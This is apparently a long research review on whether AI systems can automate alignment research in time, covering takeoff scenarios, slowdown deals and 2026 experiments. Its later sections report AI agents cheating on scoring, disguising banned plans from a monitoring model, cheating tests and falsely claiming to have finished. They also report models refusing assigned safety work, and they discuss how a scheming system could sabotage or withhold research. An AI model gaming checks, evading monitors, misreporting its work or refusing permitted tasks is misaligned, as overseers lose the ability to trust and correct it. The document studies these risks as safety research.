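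Cotra expects AI help to be weaker the further a task is from machine learning and software engineering. That help is therefore more likely to come too late for conceptual research than for experiments. As a partial remedy, she suggests that systems good at AI development could work on the missing skills, for instance by training a version that is better at moral philosophy or at defending against pandemics. But developing those skills would use up some of the time available for applying them.

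### Danger from a new kind of AI

AI assistance may also arrive on time but prepare people for the wrong systems. Steve Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that large language models will never become superintelligent. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI that learns more like a human brain. His main evidence is that the brain's design fits in a fairly small genome yet allowed people to invent farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that a fairly simple learning algorithm of this kind exists and that someone will find it.

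Byrnes guesses that this AI could learn to match a human using about one gaming graphics card. Once it did anything that looked like a step towards human-level AI, it might need only 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's earlier scenario *AI 2027*, he says, has AI developers doing millions of person-years of work to cross the same gap. He estimates that crossing it would take two years at most, and perhaps almost no time if one training run crosses the whole gap. He doubts that the new AI would be widely used before it reached superintelligence.

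Under these conditions, the new AI couldn't help much with its own alignment. Byrnes thinks that by the time it could do useful alignment research, it would need only a little more trial and error to invent superintelligence, while alignment would still require difficult conceptual work. In the meantime, he expects language models to help people as tools, much like search engines, but not to become independent researchers.

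*AI 2027* also describes a sharp takeoff, but for a different reason. Byrnes explains the difference with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which

rate of improvement = effort spent improving AI ÷ difficulty of improving it

In *AI 2027*, improving AI keeps getting harder, but AI systems put in so much effort that progress still accelerates. Developers could redirect some of that effort to safety. In Byrnes's scenario, progress is fast because improvement is easy, so developers may not have a large workforce of the new AI to redirect to safety.

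Byrnes's figures are guesses, and he says probably more than 95% of people working on AI safety see language models as on a continuous path to superintelligence. The brain shows that an efficient learning algorithm is possible, but we can't infer from it how much work separates an early AI using such an algorithm from a superhuman one. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* says the standard arguments for gradual progress apply to new kinds of AI too. For example, developers could add speed and scale to a weak system before it reached human level, so they wouldn't get all the benefits at once afterwards. Byrnes replies that something would have to hold the system back for a long time without stopping it from looking promising, and he can't see what that would be.

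*New Paradigms Won't Save You* supports part of his case. Developers have already built huge amounts of computing power, so a company willing to bet on a new approach could scale it up quickly. But the paper also argues that the leading companies won't take that risk while language models keep improving with scale, which makes an early switch less likely.

Later language models might also be able to do independent research, rather than serve only as tools. If so, people could have them study brain-like AI before anyone builds it. The share of their work that applies to brain-like AI would depend partly on what people asked them to study.

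### Delay in putting help to use

Greenblatt's estimate, which *Automating AI Safety* quotes, shows how much extra research a delay could prevent. He imagines, "quite optimistically", one year with AI systems that make safety work three times faster, followed by a year with systems that make it ten times faster. The first year would add two years of research and the second nine, for a total of 11. He assumes half of this is lost, leaving 5.5 extra years, or about six after rounding.

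The lost half includes delay, the overhead of working safely, and the difficulty of speeding up safety research in particular. The total depends heavily on the second year. If danger arrives after the first year, only one extra year of research remains. Each month that researchers spend setting up their tools loses them two months of extra research in the first year and nine in the second.

Some reasons for delay are ordinary. Wiblin worries that a company could spend most of a brief takeoff debating whether to move its AI systems to safety work. Cotra agrees that any plan that requires a sudden change of direction from a large corporation faces serious obstacles. She would like companies to steadily increase the AI labour they devote to safety, so that the final change can be smaller.

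Funders could be just as slow. At the time of Cotra's interview, a grant proposal at Open Philanthropy usually started with a fairly junior employee and passed through two to four layers of approval. She thought the foundation would need a different process to spend a billion dollars on AI labour. Wiblin pointed out that it might also hesitate for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm. Outside groups may also lack access to the best AI systems if a company far ahead of its competitors keeps them to itself.

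The most preventable reason for AI assistance to arrive too late is delay in preparing for it. *Automating AI Safety* proposes projects lasting between a week and three months that would help current coding agents do safety experiments. Researchers could write better documentation for safety software and have agents record the mistakes they make with it, so that later agents don't repeat them. They could also build standard experimental setups that let an agent try many variants of a method but not change the code that scores them. These projects would help even if full automation never comes, and they should help safety research more than AI development because the biggest gap is in specialised safety software.

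### How fast is AI research speeding up?

The best evidence on how much time is left would be a direct measurement of how much AI systems speed up AI research. METR, an organisation that tests AI abilities, made an early attempt in 2025 with a randomised trial in which software developers did some of their ordinary work with AI tools and some without. The tools slowed them down. However, the developers were highly experienced and knew the code well, and one still worked 38% faster with AI, so the result doesn't show that the tools were useless elsewhere. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she didn't expect the slowdown to last.

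AI systems have since taken on much more of the work. Anthropic's models write most of the code the company merges, and OpenAI has its "research intern". But these milestones don't show how much research has sped up. A team could write ten times as much code and still spend most of its time waiting for training runs or deciding what to try next.

Cotra wants companies to run their own trials, giving some teams the newest AI tools before others and comparing what the teams produce. To learn whether AI assistance is arriving too late, they would have to measure safety and capabilities teams separately. If AI speeds up both by a factor of ten, safety researchers work faster but have less time, because the danger also arrives sooner. If it speeds up capabilities by a factor of ten and safety by a factor of two, safety researchers lose far more time than they gain.

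Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive are less useful here. Cotra expects AI better than top human experts at all remote computer work by the early 2030s. In 2025, Byrnes gave a range of about 5 to 25 years, but he expects less warning than she does. Researchers who accept his account have little reason to relax even though superintelligence might be 20 years away, since they may get almost no AI help with it when it comes.

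### Work to finish before the help arrives

*Automating AI Safety* suggests that researchers postpone some large engineering projects until AI can do them. A researcher with a seven-month project might first finish ten small ones in six months, then do the big one with AI help in two more. If the help comes in time, she has eleven finished projects after eight months. If it doesn't, she has ten small ones and still needs seven months for the big one. She should therefore be more reluctant to postpone a project that people would need in exactly those cases where AI help is late.

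Projects with long lead times are the clearest example. Cotra says that once a takeoff begins, people should concentrate on work that produces results quickly, so slower work, including physical work such as securing data centres, has to start earlier. Equipment for verifying an international agreement on AI could take one to two years to prepare, so if work on it began during a six-month takeoff, it could not be expected to be ready in time.

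Theory that doesn't depend on today's AI architectures, or basic designs, helps most if the danger comes from a new kind of AI. Much safety research concerns the details of current language models and might be little help in understanding a brain-like AI. More general questions include how a system's goals depend on the feedback it receives, and under what conditions a system that accepts correction would keep accepting it as it became more capable. In the table, if half of the research applied to the new AI instead of a tenth, the extra research would rise from 0.7 to 3.4 years. Research that people do unaided would gain in the same proportion.

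But nobody can test such a theory on systems that don't exist yet, and a result general enough to cover every design may be too vague to help build one. Byrnes takes a narrower approach. He expects the next kind of AI to resemble the brain, so he studies brains to learn what could go wrong and what to do about it. This gives him something concrete to work on, but its value depends more on his being right about the design. General theory is the better hedge for someone who thinks a new kind of AI is likely but doesn't know what kind. It is also useful if AI systems turn out to be poor at conceptual research.

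Another hedge is to develop methods that people can apply without AI help. Cotra says that if people can't get useful safety work out of AI, "we're just on our own", and that this would be bad even with a big slowdown. A method that requires AI agents to run thousands of experiments would then be useless. A small team needs tests and precautions that it can apply to an unfamiliar system within days or weeks.

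Byrnes similarly wants people to work out how to test the next kind of AI in isolation before that kind looks important. He warns that a system that keeps learning might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later. A team would therefore have to repeat its tests instead of relying on one good result. It could rehearse the tests on current models, but it wouldn't know how well the procedure carried over to the new kind.

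### Slowing development

Slowing AI development can give people more time, but how much it helps depends on which part they slow. A ten-year ban on all AI progress would delay the help and the danger equally. People would get ten more years to work without AI help, then face the same hurried 12 months. If they instead stretched those 12 months to ten years, the help in the table's first row would add about 88 years of research rather than 6.8, assuming AI still made the work ten times faster.

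If there were a clear sign that takeoff was about to happen in one year, Cotra would want society to stretch it over at least ten. She would rather raise capabilities slowly throughout that time than stop for ten years and then let them jump. But people can't count on recognising the right moment to slow down, and if AI assistance turns out to be useless, a year of slowdown is worth as much early as late.

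*AI 2040* shows how governments might do this on a much larger scale than the pause in its roadmap for a single company. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, describes the proposed deal between the United States and China in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and then move the chips to data centres that both sides can inspect, so neither would have to trust the other. China might agree because it shares some of the same fears and because an enforced tie is better for it than losing the race.

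From the early 2030s, the two countries would let companies train stronger AI up to a shared capability limit, which they would raise together. They would stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI was about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment.

The deal can't last forever. Alexander points out that arms-control agreements tend to collapse, and that better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment too small to track. AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors would find only 98.5% of existing chips, but a government that secretly used the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. So the governments would have perhaps ten or twenty years to finish the alignment research, far longer than the few months a company could get by using up its lead.

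This would help if the takeoff is otherwise too short or organisations are slow to use AI assistance. It would also give developers time to teach AI systems the skills that safety work needs. It would help less against a new kind of AI that runs on a few ordinary chips. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once its design was known. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario raises the same objection and proposes restricting what researchers can publish about learning algorithms. Another commenter is less worried, estimating that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power.

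*AI 2040* includes attempts to slow algorithmic progress but calls for the research to be public. One commenter wants publication restricted. A reply to that proposal says that restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety claims. Another asks how the deal would survive once both governments had an efficient algorithm they could run in secret. The commenter concedes that extinction would still probably follow within three years of such a discovery, even if only the two governments had it, but the restrictions are meant to delay the discovery itself.

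Byrnes doubts that governments will regulate researchers who experiment with small models and publish the results. He also thinks campaigns against large language models can help those researchers, who can present their own work as a safer alternative. If he is right, people will need to do the theoretical work before a new kind of AI starts to look promising, because they can't count on a slowdown afterward.

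## What automated alignment research has achieved so far

The need for these hedges depends on how much alignment research AI systems can do. Since early 2026, several groups have tested this directly. The systems have done best on tasks where an automatic score shows whether an idea worked. On open-ended questions, they have run experiments competently but made little progress towards an answer.

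### Fixing failures that benchmarks measure

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that, with little human help, retrains language models to remove specific faults. The agent reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and one kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training).

Five months later, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a much larger test. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten failures in small language models, including deception, power seeking and hallucination. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. Another model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such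 as copying a stronger model's answers. If the code passed, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the score on each was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalizes uneven results. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third scores 32%, compared with 55% under an ordinary average. The program also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

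For all ten failures, the top method improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In almost every case, the methods reduced the failure in Petri, an auditing tool that simulates situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. So the agents had probably done more than learn the quirks of particular tests. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, their methods didn't transfer.

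### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of about six hours of searching. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20%.

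Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. If random variation had a standard deviation of three points (an invented figure), the top score among 150 equally good methods would be about eight points too high. That wouldn't explain the difference on deception, but it could reverse a small one. The strongest researchers at AI companies might also have done better than these 28.

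However, each agent cost only about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips they used for training. The study paid people $150 an hour, and at that rate one human idea could cost $1,200 before anyone had tested it.

Thirty runs that each started from one of the researchers' ideas did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. But all the agents had first read the same human research, and on sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one approach built on a published paper. The result suggests that agents can explore ideas close to existing ones without human guidance, but it is little evidence of whether they could make progress where no such literature exists.

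Chen and colleagues gave the version on Anthropic's blog a broader title that omits "well-characterized". The narrower title fits the evidence better. All ten failures already had public tests, and good results on those tests may not predict how a model behaves in use. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### Having one model align its successor

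In the main experiments, a strong model fixed much weaker ones. Aligning future systems may require a weaker model to fix a stronger one, so Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. This version had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic normally gives a model before release.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best set raised the early version's alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The best set had about 2,400 examples, while published training recipes for other models use hundreds of thousands or more.

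This experiment comes closest to the companies' plan, but it is weaker evidence than the main results. Sonnet 5 was optimising its score on the Petri audit itself, so the 65% doesn't come from an independent test. The score also covers only the same ten failures. The two models were nearly equal in ability, at 156 and 158 on a general index of AI capabilities. This was also a single step, whereas Greenblatt's basin requires a long chain of them.

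### Supervising a stronger model

In April 2026, Anthropic reported success on the narrow problem of training a strong model when the only available supervisor is weaker. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a small language model as the supervisor and a larger one as the student.

The score is the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's result − supervisor's result) ÷ (result with correct labels − supervisor's result)

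Suppose the supervisor judges 60% of cases correctly, and the student would reach 80% if it learned from correct labels. A PGR of 0.23 then means the student reaches 64.6% when it learns from the weak supervisor's labels, and a PGR of 0.97 means it reaches 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23 on a task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. This comparison also favours the agents, because they could invent new methods rather than only tune existing ones. But the problem had been open, and the researchers had expected several of the agents' successful ideas to fail.

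Wen and colleagues then tested two of the ideas on other tasks. Both worked on mathematics, but only one worked on programming. They also tried one of the top ideas, which had almost solved the problem on small models, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers suspect they didn't draw out enough of the model's knowledge, and they hadn't tried richer ways of doing so.

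Unlike Chen and colleagues, Wen and colleagues also found that directing the agents helped. When they gave each agent a different broad topic to explore, the group progressed faster and finished with a higher score. Without assigned topics, the agents concentrated on a few approaches.

### Cheating and refusal

A score is useful only if the agents can't raise it without solving the problem. In Wen and colleagues' study, some agents found the right answer to a test question by changing their answer to that question alone and checking whether the score rose. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, so they didn't need the weak supervisor. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and after they tried to block them, the agents found new ones.

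Chen and colleagues used stricter checks in their later study and caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. In eight, the agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the model that reviewed it, but none of those eight produced a method near the top of the rankings. The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitor recognised, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

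The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, had four frontier models act as coding assistants inside an AI company to see whether they would deliberately sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports no confirmed case of sabotage. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to do the safety work. Refusing is less dangerous than sabotage, but a developer with little time can't use an assistant that refuses.

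### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on a kind of task that benchmarks leave out. They gave an agent only the central question of a paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. One of the paper's authors then graded the result like a conference submission.

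They did this with two papers. One, partly from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control those personas, which is close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tabular data is given an unfamiliar kind of data. For each paper, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the model and further credit for experiments.

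The agents did all the engineering unaided, apart from one software bug that the team fixed. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature well enough to impress the authors. This surprised the team, because nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found a few minor results interesting but thought neither paper had really answered its question.

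The agents' first ideas were sensible and resembled the authors' own early approaches. The problems came later. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tested six approaches on small or artificial data and rejected them all within 14 hours. With more than four days left, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had tried to build could exist. Neither agent started over, and both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

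Each agent also had AI reviewers, and its own reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the papers were honest but of little interest.

These are only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They might also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They repeated the data-detection task with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software and found most of the same problems, although this agent overspent early instead of underspending. Six days was a tight limit, since the original authors had worked for months, but lack of time probably doesn't explain the failures of agents that stopped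 early with money left.

Other studies have similar findings. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) evaluated agents on long AI research tasks and concluded that they work more like engineering optimisers than independent researchers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, describes an older experiment in which reviewers judged a language model's ideas more novel than human ones. When experts carried out both sets of ideas, the advantage disappeared and the human projects got higher ratings. That experiment used models from 2024 or 2025, so it is better evidence of how misleading a promising proposal can be than of what current models can do.

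### Why a score makes such a difference

Opus 4.8 powered both the agents that beat 28 researchers at reducing alignment failures and the agents whose papers the original authors rejected. The two studies differed in their software, time limits and subjects, so the difference in results can't be traced to one cause. But when methods are scored, an agent can make up for poor judgement by trying 150 of them, most of them bad, and keeping the best.

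Suppose that only 3% of an agent's ideas are good. Among 150 independent attempts, the chance of at least one good idea is

1 − 0.97¹⁵⁰ ≈ 99%

and a reliable score would pick it out. Real attempts aren't independent, because agents tend to repeat similar ideas, so the true chance would be lower. Without a score, someone has to judge which ideas are good, and the latest evidence suggests that AI systems aren't much help with this.

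*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers rated proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and rated one proposal much higher than the other. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, preferred the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, and most models did little better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the original researchers 77% of the time.

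With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten points either way. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions. The test measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research.

If a judge approves or rejects ideas with 60% accuracy, and 3% of the ideas are good, the share of good ideas among those it approves is

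(0.03 × 0.6) ÷ (0.03 × 0.6 + 0.97 × 0.4) ≈ 4%

With 77% accuracy, the share is about 9%. This estimate is rough, since choosing between two proposals isn't the same as approving one, but it shows a problem with Leike's hope that people could pick the best of a million AI-generated proposals. If most proposals are poor, even experts would approve far more bad ones than good ones, and they would have to test the approved proposals to tell which were good.

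*Aligning Autoresearch* (30 October 2026) had humans and agents create AI benchmarks together, and found that the humans still contributed most by coming up with ideas for what to do. The paper also introduces a test of whether agents can locate where a system has cheated on its task, and current agents didn't do this well enough. This is worrying if developers want agents to check one another's alignment research.

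### Work inside OpenAI

OpenAI studied its researchers' real work, which usefully complements these experiments, and found that people stepped in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. But the finding covers AI research in general, and the researchers chose which tasks to give the agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes, which may well include the research that is hardest to judge.

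The figure also doesn't distinguish a one-line clarification from help that saved the task, so it can't show how many tasks would have failed without human help. OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output, and people still decided which ideas and results to pursue.

### How far this should move the estimates

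The researcher in the worked example gave the success world a 40% chance. Suppose she multiplied an 80% chance that AI systems will be able to do measurable alignment research in time by a 50% chance that everything else then goes well, including research that has no score. Chen and colleagues' results might persuade her to raise the 80% to 95%, which would bring the overall chance to about 48%. If the rejected papers and the TASTE results then persuaded her to lower the 50% to 40%, the overall chance would fall to 38%.

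She could take all of this evidence seriously and still barely change her view, because most of her doubt was not about measurable research. She would have to lower the 50% to about 22% before independent research became the better first use of her time.

The results could still change which projects she chooses. She might have planned to spend a year designing training methods against sycophancy, but agents can now search for such methods in two days. Chen and colleagues suggest that people build the benchmarks, agents search for methods that do well on them, and people refine what the agents find. Wen and colleagues likewise expect designing good evaluations to become the main bottleneck. Failures nobody has noticed have no benchmark, so agents have nothing to optimise. Chen and colleagues propose training a model on the failures of past AI systems to predict what will go wrong in the next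 one.

She would learn little more about the success world from another good result on public benchmarks. A paper on an open alignment question that its original authors would accept would be much stronger evidence, especially if agents could produce such papers repeatedly. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

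## When AI assistance is unreliable

Kirgis and colleagues could tell that their agents' papers were poor because the graders had spent months on the same questions. A developer that uses AI systems for new alignment research will rarely have such graders, so it could accept bad research without noticing. That research may contain honest errors, where a system that isn't trying to deceive anyone produces plausible but wrong work, or sabotage, where a scheming system corrupts its research or holds back good work. A check that catches most honest errors can still miss sabotage.

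### Three kinds of research

How easily people catch an error depends on how they judge the work. Carlsmith uses this to divide research into three kinds.

| Kind of research | Example from alignment | How people judge it |
|---|---|---|
| A number to improve | Making a model flatter its users less often | They measure the rate again |
| Normal science | Showing that a model trained to write insecure code becomes misaligned in other ways | They run more experiments and see whether the explanation fits |
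| Conceptual research | Deciding whether a set of test results shows that a more capable model is safe | They think and argue about it |

Numerical scoring leaves the least to human judgement. Chen and colleagues set agents to work on ten alignment failures and used a program to score their methods, so the agents didn't have to persuade anyone that a method was good. People only had to decide whether the benchmarks measured the right thing.

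Normal science has no single score, so researchers ask whether an experiment was informative, what else could explain the result and what the explanation predicts. Carlsmith thinks they have a good record of answering such questions because experiments and mathematics correct their mistakes. For example, when researchers trained a model not to write down its intention to cheat, which seemed an obvious way to stop the cheating, the model hid its intentions and kept cheating. Progress is harder in fields such as economics and neuroscience, where scientists can't freely run experiments, but alignment researchers can rerun a model and examine its internals at will.

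In conceptual research, people have to act on an answer without first seeing whether it is right. Whether research counts as conceptual depends on how people can check an idea, not on how much insight it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because physicists could test its predictions. Questions can also move between categories. For example, researchers could once only argue about whether models would deceive their trainers, but now they can run experiments on the question.

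*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) includes an example of an error that no experiment would expose. An argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from two plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. According to a critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because the first premise only describes what she believes, and the moral claim comes in with the second. Three experts gave the critique overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 called it excellent and gave it 0.9. Newer models may well get this example right, but a reader who found the critique convincing would have had no reason to look for the mistake.

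### Why errors by AI are harder to catch

People make conceptual mistakes too, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives several reasons to expect AI systems' mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human feedback doesn't remove errors that reviewers overlook. AI systems also make mistakes that no person would make, so nobody thinks to check for them. For instance, an agent might save a secret test of scheming in a file whose name reveals the test to the model being tested. AI systems also produce far more research than people can read carefully, and may eventually rely on concepts that people don't have.

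Even if each paper is sound, people can go wrong in combining them. Suppose a developer starts with a 50% chance that its next model is scheming. Ten papers then each provide evidence that halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 in 1,024 and the risk to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten depend on one theory of how models form goals, and there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers show nothing. The risk is then

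0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0.1% ≈ 10%

which is about a hundred times higher. Another ten papers based on the same theory would leave it at 10%. AI systems are likely to produce this kind of evidence, because copies of a model share the same training and so tend to share the same blind spots.

In most fields, later work corrects such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an aether, until an experiment and a better theory changed their minds. In alignment, the correction may come only after a developer has released a dangerous model. Carlsmith contrasts this with capabilities research, where a mistake might ruin a training run but the team can try again.

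### Is honest error the bigger danger?

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Wentworth describes what he considers the most typical path to catastrophe. A company asks its first really useful AI researchers how to align superintelligence, and they produce "slop", work that only looks fine at first glance. The company can't test the proposed solution without building a superintelligence, so it persuades itself that the problem is solved and goes ahead. In one version, the AI comes up with clever arguments for the safety team's favourite ideas. In another, someone correctly shows that the AI isn't scheming, but that doesn't make its solution work.

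Wentworth considers 2–20% a sensible estimate of the chance that early systems scheme successfully, but he thinks most of the risk lies elsewhere. If the chance is 10%, and slop leads to disaster in half of the remaining cases (an invented figure), the risk of disaster is 45% from slop and 10% from scheming. Scheming would be the larger risk only if slop caused disaster in fewer than about 11% of the remaining cases.

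He criticises AI control, which he says deals only with deliberate deception by early systems. Buck Shlegeris, one of its main proponents, replied that he found this a very unconvincing reason to devote less than about 20% of safety research to control. He thinks that preventing early systems from escaping or massively sabotaging research is robustly good. He also favours work on getting useful research out of systems that aren't scheming, but considers it a separate problem.

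Eight months later, Wentworth commented that he and Shlegeris had found their main disagreement but never argued it out. Wentworth expects early scheming to be unlikely or fairly easy to fix, and Shlegeris doesn't. So neither has made a detailed case for his estimate. A researcher could accept Wentworth's ranking and still work on scheming if she thought she could reduce that risk by more. Honest error can also make scheming more dangerous, since a company might rely on a flawed study when judging a scheming model safe.

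### Judging the results instead of the reasoning

A developer might try to avoid judging an AI's reasoning by testing the models that its methods produce. Irving, Korbak and Hilton argue in *Automation collapse* that this saves less human work than it seems to. They compare three ways to use AI in safety research:

- People design a safety method, and AI systems fill in the details.
- AI systems design the method, and people judge it by experiments on the resulting models.
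- AI systems design the method, and people check its reasoning as well as the experiments.

Suppose an agent invents a training method and the resulting model passes every test. This shows that the model is safe only if the tests would have caught any dangerous model the agent might have produced. Someone therefore has to explain why the tests would do so, given what the agent was free to do. If people won't rely on the AI's own reasoning, they have to write that explanation themselves before they start. They also have to deal with the known problems of human-designed methods, such as consistent human errors that an AI could exploit. The arrangement then becomes a human-designed safety method with details supplied by AI.

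Such a method could still make research much faster, but Irving, Korbak and Hilton argue that it needs the same scrutiny as any other human-designed method. They add that if people find a good argument for it, the argument might also work for a simpler setup with weaker models, which would be easier to analyse and secure.

Reading the AI's reasoning doesn't entirely avoid the problem either. A commenter on the post points out that people would still need some reason to trust a human reader's judgment that an argument is right, especially if the argument is unlike anything the reader has seen before.

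### Can experiments improve the judging?

Carlsmith's plan to automate alignment research in stages relies on experiments to improve people's methods for judging conceptual research. This sounds circular, because people would seem to need good conceptual research to know whether the methods had improved. He replies that people may be able to build an AI that does physics without doing much physics themselves, and that they may similarly be able to rely mainly on experiments to build one that does conceptual alignment research.

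Suppose developers want to know whether a debate between two AI systems helps people judge difficult questions. They test it on 1,000 questions whose answers they know but the judges don't. The judges are right 60% of the time without the debate and 90% of the time with it. Because the developers know the answers, they can measure this gain without relying on debate itself. They then use debate to judge whether a new model is safe, which assumes that debate works as well on a question with no known answer.

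More experiments can make this assumption more plausible, for example if the judges still score 90% as the questions become harder and more philosophical. But people will always have to extrapolate from questions they can check to ones they can't, and justifying that extrapolation is itself conceptual research. The plan is circular if AI systems provide the justification and people judge it using the same debate method, but not if people can produce and judge it by themselves.

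Carlsmith's plan requires people to be able to show that an alignment MVP is safe. He accepts that this is partly a conceptual project, but he is cautiously optimistic that it needs no major conceptual advance that people can't test. His reply therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a huge amount of research done by AIs would still depend on a small amount of human reasoning, and a mistake in that reasoning could undermine all of the research.

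The comparison with physics helps Carlsmith less here, because people can test an AI physicist's theories against nature. A commenter on his essay notes that capabilities research can ultimately rely on objective measures such as revenue or chip production, while alignment research has only human judgement, which may be faulty. The commenter thinks alignment may therefore be inherently harder to automate, however much effort people put in. If so, AI help with safety is more likely to come too late.

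### Sabotage and withheld research

If a system may be scheming, people have to check its work more strictly. Carlsmith compares this to a manager reviewing an employee's work, who has to be much stricter if she suspects the employee wants the company to fail than if she is only looking for ordinary mistakes. Scientists' good record of judging research is less reassuring here, because they have rarely faced much deliberate sabotage.

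Suppose a team reruns 50 of an AI system's 1,000 experiments, chosen at random. If one experiment in five contains an accidental error, the chance that all 50 are sound is about 1 in 70,000, so the team will almost certainly find at least one error. But if the system has corrupted a single experiment on which the whole safety case depends, the chance that the team reruns it is 5%. To catch it reliably, the team would have to check every result the safety case depends on.

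Reviewers normally trust a colleague's paper partly because of its content and partly because they know she is trying to get things right. If an AI system might be scheming, they can't assume good intentions, so they have to judge its work entirely on content. That is easier for experiments and proofs than for conceptual research. The system's good work in biology is also weaker evidence that its alignment research is good, because a schemer might do excellent biology and poor alignment research. Even a reviewer who catches all the bad work may never learn of a good idea that the system withheld.

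Tests in 2026 have found models taking unauthorised actions. In the study by Chen and colleagues, for example, models tried to disguise banned plans. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* also quotes figures from system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

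These figures come from tasks that invite cheating, so they don't measure how often models cheat in ordinary work. They also don't show that the models were scheming, since a model can cheat to finish a task without any longer-term aim. In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. But people can't rely on a system's own account of what it has done.

### Better ways to judge research

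If AI research is unreliable, ways of judging work that nobody can test become especially valuable. The evidence is mixed on whether other AI systems can do the judging. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared AI judges with 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas. No AI judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the experts', so they accounted for at most about 12% of the variation. The models, all from 2025, tended to give every idea a fairly good rating.

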